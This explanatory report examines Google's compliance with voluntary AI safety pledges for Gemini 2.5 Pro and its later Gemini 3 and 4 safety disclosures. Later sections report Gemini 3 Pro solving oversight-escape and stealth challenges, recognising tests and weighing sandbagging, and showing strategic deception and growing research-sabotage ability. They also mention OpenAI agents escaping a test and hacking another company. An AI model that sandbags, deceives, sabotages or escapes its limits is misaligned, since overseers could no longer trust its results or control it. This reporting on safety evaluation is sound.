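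PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Only 14 sit in the House of Commons. Another 22 are members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The best-known signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

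The signatories complained that Google had released the model with no safety report, had followed up with a "minimal" model card that gave no real detail on outside testing, and had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies had tested it. They were especially troubled that a company which had helped to set these standards was among the first to abandon them. They asked Google to:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
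- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and independent groups are testing the model, and when.

Google denied the charge the same day. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. In April, according to Fortune, the company had called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". Neither statement addressed a specific clause. But Google now named some of its outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had received the model only after its release.

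### Three sets of promises

The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit. Britain published the commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), though TIME and Fortune both dated the summit to February 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs.

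Google had made similar promises twice before. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. That October the G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that agreed to follow it.

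| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | "The most advanced AI systems" | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Public reports | For "all new significant model public releases" | For "all new significant releases" | On capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
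| Deadline for reports | None | None | None |
| Testing before release | In the introduction only | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing | Yes, for major releases | Yes, alongside internal tests | "As appropriate" |
| Lifespan | Until regulation covers the same issues | Open to revision | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons |
| Independent check | None | None at first, but monitoring tools planned | None |

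All three cover only the most advanced models, so a company that trails its rivals has promised less than one that leads. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly covered, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". OpenAI relied on the same limit that spring when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan.

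The only Seoul pledge with a deadline required each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google published its framework four days before it signed the pledges. Eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

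### Assessing the risks before deployment

In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outside parties such as independent evaluators or their home governments.

Before the release, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyday harms, but for severe risks it may have relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0, and all the outside testing it has described in detail came later. On a strict reading, a company must assess the model it is about to release, and must cover severe risks because they are the main subject of the commitments. Results for an older model aren't enough on this reading when the new one turns out to be much better at hacking, so Google broke paragraph I if its severe-risk tests came after 25 March.

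On a lenient reading, assessing a risk is broader than running tests. If the last model was far from dangerous, a developer may reasonably conclude that the next one is safe to release while testing continues. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the choice about outside evaluations to the company. The UK AISI has no special standing under this paragraph of the commitments, because a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though DeepMind is in London.

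Google's practice weakens the case for excusing it on outside testing. Google wrote in its technical report that its outside testing programme focuses on its most capable models and the largest jumps in ability, and that it included Gemini 2.5 Pro for that reason. It is hard to see why outside testing would be appropriate for this model in May but not in March.

Google may have breached paragraph I, but this is unproven. Even PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the paragraph. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates of its severe-risk tests.

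### Reporting to the public

The pledge to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations, which the press quoted most often, is in the introduction, not the eight numbered paragraphs. In the introduction, the companies promise to follow "current best practices" and list several of them. Twenty-two days after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published its first safety results for the model.

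Read literally, the pledge allows this. It sets no deadline, although its drafters set one for the safety frameworks. It also mentions capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, but not the results of safety tests. Google's launch-day benchmark table reported capabilities but not limitations.

The phrase "current best practices" gives some support to a strict reading of the commitments. Google researchers proposed model cards in a 2018 paper and said they should accompany released models. According to TIME, OpenAI published safety reports on launch day for GPT-5 and most of its other recent releases. A report is also far less useful once millions of people are using the model, because it is partly meant to help them decide whether to rely on it.

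But the industry's practice was inconsistent. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. Google did not break the wording of this pledge, though it fell well short of a standard its own researchers had set.

Paragraph VII adds a broader duty to be open about how companies carry out the other commitments. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information, if the damage from publishing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share this information with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

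These exceptions could justify leaving out the details of a hacking test or a method for getting past a safeguard, but they can't easily justify waiting a month to disclose that the tests had taken place and what they broadly found. Google invoked neither exception in the replies that Fortune and TIME published. On 28 April it also disclosed that the model had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, an awkward finding that a company looking for excuses might have withheld.

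Google complied with most of paragraph VII late, though a lenient reader can still call this compliance because the paragraph has no deadline either. Google has yet to comply with the requirement to be open about whether it assessed the risks *before* deployment. Its account on that point has become less clear over time, and it dropped the words "prior to release" from the May edition of the model card.

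### Explaining the role of governments

Google most clearly failed to keep the promise in Paragraph VIII, where companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. Its technical report later mentioned an unnamed "government body" but gave no other account of what governments had done. Google did not name the UK AISI until 29 August, 157 days after the model's release.

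On a lenient reading, paragraph VIII concerns a company's general process and does not require it to name its testers or report on each model separately. By June, Google had explained its process in some detail. Google may also have had reasons to be discreet. The British government declines to discuss which models its institute is testing, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

This defence works for private testers but not for governments, which the clause names as its first example. The phrase "if at all" also made the promise easy to keep, because a company that had shown its model to no government could comply by saying so. Google could have complied in April with one sentence to Fortune. PauseAI's verdict that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII is fair for the period up to 29 August. The clause sets no date, but Google was asked for the information it covers and declined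 to give it. Google has still not said publicly whether the American institute, part of its home government, tested the model.

### A change that Google did not explain

The letter's signatories overlooked another obligation, which became more important a few weeks later. The introduction to the Seoul commitments allows companies to change their approach, but they must then tell the public, "including their reasons". Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the agreed thresholds.

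In September 2025 Google deleted from its Frontier Safety Framework the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold, and the new version does not explain why. That sentence was the framework's only statement about pausing development, so removing it changed Google's approach to paragraph IV, and the duty to give reasons for such a change is not qualified by "as appropriate". This is a plainer breach than a late model card, even if, as a lenient reader could argue, the framework still bars the release of a dangerous model without approval and Google remains bound by paragraph IV whatever its own document contains.

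### The White House and G7 pledges

The White House commitments fit the Gemini 2.5 Pro case better in one respect, because the duty to report applies to "public releases" and Google could not avoid it by calling a public model experimental. The report should include the safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing. The card of 16 April had no results on dangerous capabilities, so it fell short on content as well as timing. Google mostly made up for this on 28 April. As in Seoul, the numbered commitment has no deadline, so Google can say it published the required report.

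Google's record on outside testing is harder to defend. Its first White House commitment was to internal and external red-teaming, with a detailed programme for all major releases in scope. The introduction to the commitments said companies had a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which included external testing and publishing the results. As far as its published record shows, Google did neither before 25 March. Its best reply is that the introduction sets out principles and only the eight numbered items are commitments, though it had met the stricter standard with Gemini Ultra.

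The G7 code is the clearest of the three on timing. It says organisations should test at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", using internal and independent outside tests. Google's late outside testing did not meet this standard. Organisations should also publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on every significant new release. But the code is explicitly voluntary guidance and mostly lists things organisations "should" do, so failing to follow it is a weaker charge than breaking a promise. The G7 planned monitoring tools with the OECD's help. Under the resulting scheme, Google has described how it tests its models in general, but that description does not show what it did before a particular launch.

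### When is a model deployed?

Much of the dispute depends on which date counts as the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Seoul commitments don't define "deployment". If it was 17 June, when the model became generally available, Google published its model card two months early and its technical report the same day, and outsiders had tested a recent version beforehand. If it was 25 March, the card was three weeks late, the technical report was twelve weeks late, and the outside tests came after deployment.

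There is a case for letting a few trusted testers try an unfinished model without requiring a full safety report first. Developers can learn a lot from such a limited release, and requiring the report would push companies to skip that stage and go straight to a full launch.

The signatories' definition avoids this problem because it depends on public access. They wrote that when anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all free users of its app within four days. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared this in TIME to a car maker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar comparison in Fortune that April. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since a chatbot's mistakes seldom kill anyone. But a criminal who wants help with a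 cyberattack gets the same help whether the model is labelled "experimental" or "final".

Google's reading would also allow a company to avoid reporting altogether, as Google did with Gemini 2.0 Pro. The May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) covers both the experimental version of 25 March and the later preview, so Google abandoned the distinction for that model. The signatories' definition is better, and under it Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

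### Was the letter fair?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised both the letter and its demands, although he does not defend lax standards. He first objected that the pledge to report publicly sets no deadline, and he thought the same of the White House commitment. Supporters of the letter replied that a promise to inform people normally means informing them in time to be useful. Google could have written a two-month grace period into the promise if it had wanted one.

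He also argued that public release is a poor moment to demand information about a model's abilities, because most of the risk comes from how companies use their models internally. This is a serious policy argument, and paragraph I partly supports it, since the duty to assess risks covers a model's whole life. But the argument does not excuse Google from its promises about deployment. Supporters of the letter added that information about public releases is better than nothing, and that outsiders currently have the most leverage over those releases.

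One alternative raised in the exchange was to require reports within a month of release, which would give staff less reason to rush their tests. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but the company's results on severe risks would have missed it by three days.

Stein-Perlman's third objection was that other companies do much worse. He ranked Google at least third for publishing test results, and thought Meta and xAI were far behind. The available rankings mostly support him. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence to score 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight White House commitments. Google scored 76.7 per cent, behind OpenAI (83.3) and Anthropic (80.0); the average was 53. The evidence ends in December 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper gives credit for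 any constructive step, even if the company also did things that contradicted it. In July 2026, according to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C each, Anthropic a C+ and xAI a failing grade.

PauseAI chose Google partly for practical reasons. DeepMind is based in London, where British politicians have some influence. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too. Supporters also pointed out that few people knew of Google's failings, whereas Meta and xAI already had poor reputations. How Google compares with other companies is a good reason to criticise them as well, but it is irrelevant to whether Google kept its own promise.

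The supporters complained mainly about testing. They could have accepted a report a month late, but the delay suggested to them that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had not let outsiders test it at all. After they set out the clauses, Stein-Perlman accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that perhaps he did not care much about these particular ones.

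### The British government's response

On 24 June 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the technology secretary would hold talks with Google about its compliance, according to *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. On 2 July he was asked for his assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a minister in his department, gave both questions the same answer before the letter appeared. She said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers, and that it welcomed Google's recent safety framework. She did not say whether Google had complied.

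Peter Kyle, who was Britain's technology secretary when the letter came out, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. TIME reported that by February 2025 Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to stay closer to the Trump administration. In the United States, the Biden administration, which had obtained the 2023 pledges, was out of office. Wang and colleagues note that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' commitments.

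Britain has since sought closer cooperation with Google. In December 2025 a minister described a "non-binding" memorandum of understanding between the government and Google DeepMind, according to Parallel Parliament. DeepMind would also give the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, according to a February 2026 parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This could fix what went wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro if the access comes before release, but the answer contained no such promise.

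The public may not be able to tell. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 which other companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament. The institute aims to publish its results where it can. But if a company doesn't disclose its government testers, the British government will not necessarily do so either, so in practice paragraph VIII depends on the company's willingness to disclose them.

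### What a pledge is worth without a judge

Nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company has kept any of the three sets of promises. There are no penalties, and each company decides what "appropriate" means and when it has been open enough. Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House commitments had a basic design flaw, because nobody created a way to monitor them or to tell the public what companies had done. They warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommended precise goals, agreed evidence of success, and public reports that outsiders can verify. The three requests in the letter to Hassabis would make similar improvements to the Seoul commitments by defining deployment, setting a timetable and naming the testers.

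Voluntary pledges have some advantages over law. Governments can agree them quickly, and companies can try different methods while the science of testing is still young. Pledges also give critics a text to hold a company to. Paragraph VIII allowed 60 politicians to accuse Google of breaking its word, and the company answered Fortune's question about government testers the same day. Without that paragraph, Google could have treated the question as none of the public's business. Publicity therefore enforced the pledge to some extent, but it took five months, with the model public since March, and Google gave only a few names and a rough date.

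Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who had criticised Google's first model card, argued in April 2025 that lawmakers would need to write enforceable transparency rules if companies kept breaking their promises. A law with the same vague wording would not have helped much, because a court would still have had to decide what "as appropriate" means. The law would also have needed to set dates and define its terms.

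British ministers have not committed to such a law. In May 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were insufficient. He pointed to existing regulation of AI where people use it and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Neither covers the testing of a frontier model before release. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before deployment.

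## Safety reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google published safety results for each of its next four leading models on or close to the day of public release, rather than weeks later, as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later reports were also fuller, and Google now tested for severe risks before release. But it did not name the groups that tested Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and it changed the definition of one danger level between those two models, which made their results hard to compare.

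| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 19 February 2026 | Mid-October 2026, after a restricted release on 30 September |
| Documentation lag | None | None for the card, at most 12 days for the longer report | None | About none |
| Length | 20 pages | 8-page card and 25-page report | 9 pages | At least 92 pages |
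| Outside testing | Interim results only | Before release, on an earlier version | Not mentioned | Sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation |

thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, credited Google with doing better on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 because the card and safety results came with the public release.

### A release with the main question open

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out on 1 August, the day paying subscribers got the model. Criticism that spring may have prompted its publication, but the British parliamentarians' letter cannot have, because it came four weeks later.

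Google reported that Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Eight Google experts and seven outsiders had worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chances. They thought it would help substantially more than searching the web at some stages. Google could not yet tell whether the model had reached the critical level itself and wrote that this needed further study.

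Google released the model anyway, with protections suited to one that had reached the level. It limited how much each subscriber could use the model and added controls to block dangerous answers. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including weapons specialists, who could have accounts closed. Google reasoned that making such a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, giving its monitoring several chances to catch an attempt. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before the launch.

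This was a cautious way to handle an uncertain result, and a clear improvement on Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for a month before Google disclosed that it had crossed the hacking threshold. But Google did not publish the safety case, so outsiders could not check it. Its outside testers had delivered only interim findings on weapons and hacking, and were still testing whether the model would deceive its overseers.

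### The hacking tests: 11 of 12, then 0 of 13

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) summarizes the model's results on severe risks in one page, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives them at length. Google concluded that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). The model met the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had.

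Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's existing hacking test, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts counted both after reading the transcripts and judging that it could probably have solved them in the intended way. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, against 100 for 2.5 Pro, but it had more tools, including web search. Google warned that the results were not directly comparable.

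A test can no longer measure much improvement once a model scores 11 out of 12. Google had expected this and had worked with the same outside supplier on 13 harder challenges. The older challenges each test a single skill, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, while the new ones simulate whole attacks. The model must scout a target, break in, map the network and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the new challenges, and Google concluded from this that the model was still below the critical level.

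The new test is closer to a real attack, so the conclusion is probably right. But the test is crude, because a model that completed three of the four stages would score zero, the same as one that failed at the start. Google called the results preliminary and gave no partial scores. An attacker with some skill could complete one stage without help and use the model for the rest, and the critical level concerns that kind of help.

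By the spring of 2025, the alert threshold no longer gave Google a safety margin for hacking, so the company has since had to show that each new model is still below the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than its predecessor but, after extra tests, still fell short of that level. Google did not publish the scores.

### How the weapons threshold moved

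Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for weapons help in August 2025. On 22 September, Google published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which redefined the capability level for weapons help. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold in November.

| | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might be helped | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
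| What the help must lead to | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios |
| Experts' finding | Substantial uplift at some stages | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| Critical level | Undecided at release | Not reached |

The most important change was that the definition moved from ability to expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how bad it would be. For example, a model might explain one difficult stage of making a pathogen very well but be unable to get a novice past the next stage. This improves the novice's abilities but barely changes the chance of a successful attack. Such help counted heavily under the old definition, but now counts only if it makes the whole attack more likely or more damaging.

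Google explained the change by saying that it had previously focused on "model capability in isolation" and now assessed the harm a model might do in the real world. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) had presented the revised levels as sharper definitions. There is a good argument for the change, since answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Google cited a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that compared novices doing physical laboratory work with and without AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded part of the trial. Google considered the preliminary results in its assessment but did not report them.

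The objection is that Google changed the measure just after a model had crossed the threshold, and the next model then fell below it. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of biology does not seem to have been weaker than that of the earlier Deep Think model. On multiple-choice tests, it did significantly better on the LAB-Bench biology questions, with a notable gain in the cloning section, and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. Deep Think's extra reasoning does not explain the difference either, because Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro with a Deep Think mode and found consistent results.

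Expected harm is also harder to check than ability. Google admits that its estimates are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It keeps the details of its scenarios private to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, and has published no figure for "severe scale". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the definition. Google could have settled this by judging Gemini 3 Pro against both the old and new definitions. It said further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the critical level after all, but it did not publish that analysis.

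The two expert panels are the best evidence that the new result reflected a real difference. In August, the experts thought Deep Think gave substantial help at some stages. In November, they found that Gemini 3 Pro offered little beyond what was on the web, apart from saving time. But the panels used different methods, and the November experts compared the model's help with a prepared summary of what the internet alone would provide, which is a more careful baseline than an expert's general impression of a web search.

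The new definition is probably better than the old one, and Google kept its weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change did not leave the public less protected. It did weaken the framework's credibility, because a threshold is a weak commitment if the company redefines it after reaching it. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information. Three months later, it described the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode as "highly accurate and actionable", but again placed the model below the alert threshold because critical stages still lacked detail.

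### Other results for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro

Google measured progress towards automated AI research with RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that take a person several hours. A score of 1 means a model matches a human expert's solution. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google placed all three models below its alert threshold, but the documents do not give the threshold's value, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to it.

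To test for harmful manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to change their minds, and others read flashcards with arguments on the topic. Google compared changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate money or sign a petition. On the most favourable measure of changed beliefs, the odds of success were 3.6 times higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no better at persuading people, and Google found it well short of the alert threshold. Unlike most safety tests, the study measured effects on real people, but a single online conversation is a poor guide to the effects of months of contact with a chatbot.

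Google tested whether its models could escape oversight, with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven challenges that required it to understand and change its own circumstances, and one of four that required it to act unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three of the eleven that no earlier model could solve reliably, but it was inconsistent on the others.

Tests like these are useful only if the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to appear safe, which researchers call sandbagging. Google found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its situation was artificial, including one where it called a task "likely a test". In another, it considered sandbagging and rejected it. Google searched for cases of sandbagging and found none. It did not have to publish these transcripts, and a company interested only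 in appearances would probably have left them out.

The results for everyday harms are still hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in text, by 10.4 percentage points, but more often in answers about images, by 3.1 points. Staff found that nearly all the failures behind the worse scores were false alarms or "not egregious". As in the spring, Google published only the differences, not the underlying rates. It said Gemini 3 Pro's main weaknesses were jailbreaks, which it called an open research problem, and possible deterioration in long conversations.

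### Outside testers without names

In August 2025 Google told TIME which outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro in November, it went back to the term "third party evaluator(s)" and did not say whether any of them was a government body.

The testing itself had improved. Google's outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro early enough for their findings to inform the release decision. They tested "a similar earlier version" rather than the final model, which is hard to avoid because outside tests take weeks and developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. Google ran its standard capability tests on the final version, found no material change, and repeated a limited number of weapons tests as a precaution.

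The testers found more than Google's summary table conveyed:

- In chemistry and biology, the model saved time for people with technical training but was of little use to those with less, and sometimes hindered them.
- For radiological and nuclear weapons, testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- In hacking, it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had trouble with hard ones.
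- Its ability to sabotage AI research had grown since earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
- It showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google's experts accepted that this deception could affect users in rare real-world cases, but they thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation. Google also reported results from outside tests on extremism and harm to democracy, which it had left out of its Gemini 2.5 report. Testers sent about 75,000 prompts and found few openly harmful answers.

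Google described the outside testers' findings on weapons, hacking and research sabotage as consistent with its own. Readers cannot check this because Google chose the testers, summarised their work and did not publish their reports. If Google had named the groups, other researchers could at least judge their expertise and ask whether they agreed with the summary.

Google was also less specific about who approved the release of Gemini 3 Pro. It said only that the launch had gone through "Google's internal decision making processes", whereas for Deep Think it had said that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case and made release decisions.

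Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention outside testers, although Google's own tests had shown the model to be more capable. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for much of the rest, including known limitations, safety policies and safeguards. This is defensible for a model built on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google did run a full set of its own severe-risk tests. By publishing separate results for a later version, Google also did better than Kevin Bankston had feared in April 2025.

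### Gemini 4: defenders first, then everyone

With Gemini 4 Argon, Google changed the order of release. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users, from 30 September 2026, were vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, who could use the model without its usual guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. The early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a model of similar ability.

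On 13 October Google published its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, along with a shorter explanation for general readers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The report is more than three times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. One chapter covers tests of how much harmful use Google's safeguards catch and how well they resist jailbreaks. It deals with hacking and CBRN weapons, the two fields in which earlier Gemini models had crossed an alert threshold. Google's other safeguards included monitoring after launch, closing accounts, and "AI control", meaning measures to contain a model that might act against its developers' wishes.

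Google also wrote far more about loss of control for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro, including an assessment of whether Argon cheats at tasks or exceeds its instructions. Google found that AI was automating parts of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly sped up the whole process.

The delay before Argon's safety report came out depends on whether it is counted from the public launch or from the day the defenders received the model. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a software directory, places the launch two weeks before 28 October, so the public probably got Argon at about the same time as the report. Counted from the day the defenders received it, the delay was at most 13 days. It may have been shorter, because Google DeepMind lists only the date it last updated each model card, and Argon's card could have had an earlier edition.

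Google repeated the procedure with its next, stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected defenders had access at first, while Google gathered feedback and improved the guardrails. The general release followed on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Developers could use the model through Google's paid service and consumers through the most expensive Gemini subscription. The defenders kept a specialised version with fewer guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

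In its first announcement, Google reported Carbon's scores on three cybersecurity tests, which it had run without guardrails, and said that no attack had succeeded when an outside company tested the model with instructions hidden in material it reads, according to TrustList. Google also said it was taking part in the American government's voluntary testing of models before release. This was more open than its approach to Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it had never said whether the American institute tested that model.

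The newest entry on Google's list of model cards was dated 5 November, and the list did not include Carbon, although the defenders had been using it for about a week. Google may have added a card with the general release five days later. The gap before then resembles the one for Argon and suggests that Google publishes safety documents when a model becomes available to the public, as the parliamentarians had asked, rather than when people outside the company first use it.

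### What the law required at each release

Besides criticism, Google faced two new laws on advanced AI models. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, the day after Google released Deep Think. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

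| Release | AI Act duties | EU fines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Began a day later | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Yes | No | Signed but not in force |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act mostly requires developers to inform regulators, not the public. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and Google said on 30 July that it would sign. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's severe risks when they put it on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find suitable ones or the model is about as safe as one already assessed. They need to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the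 risks.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

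European law seems to have influenced what Google wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro documents. The model card has new entries on the models that Gemini 3 Pro derives from, its distribution channels and its acceptable uses, none of which had its own heading in the Deep Think card. It also lists the sources of the training data, including material from web crawlers, licensed data and data from Google's users. The AI Act requires documentation on these subjects. In the longer report, Google used the Act's own term when it referred to its "systemic risk assessment".

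Legal duties alone do not explain how much Google disclosed. Google published Deep Think's card before either law applied, although it had just agreed to sign the European code. SB 53 came into force between the Gemini 3 Pro report and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, yet the later card was much thinner. It did not cover the role of outside evaluators, which SB 53 requires a developer to summarise for a substantially modified frontier model. Google could argue that its reference to the earlier report was enough, or that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not modified substantially.

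SB 53 also settles part of the argument over when a model counts as deployed. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so labels such as "experimental" make no difference. Google gave Argon and Carbon to defenders to search their own software for flaws, which looks more like use than evaluation. If so, Google had to publish a transparency report for each model on the first day of its Fairwind release, 30 September for Argon and 28 October for Carbon.

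## Race position against other explanations

If companies cut corners on safety because they are behind, Google should have been least careful in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was well ahead, and should have improved as Gemini caught up. Across the industry, the companies furthest behind should also be the least careful.

The table compares Google's main releases. Documentation lag is the number of days between a model becoming publicly available and its first published safety results.

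| Release | Race position | Known internal warnings | Documentation lag | Outside testing before release | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Far behind | Staff and reviewers thought it was not ready | No test results at launch | Selected outside users | A limited experiment |
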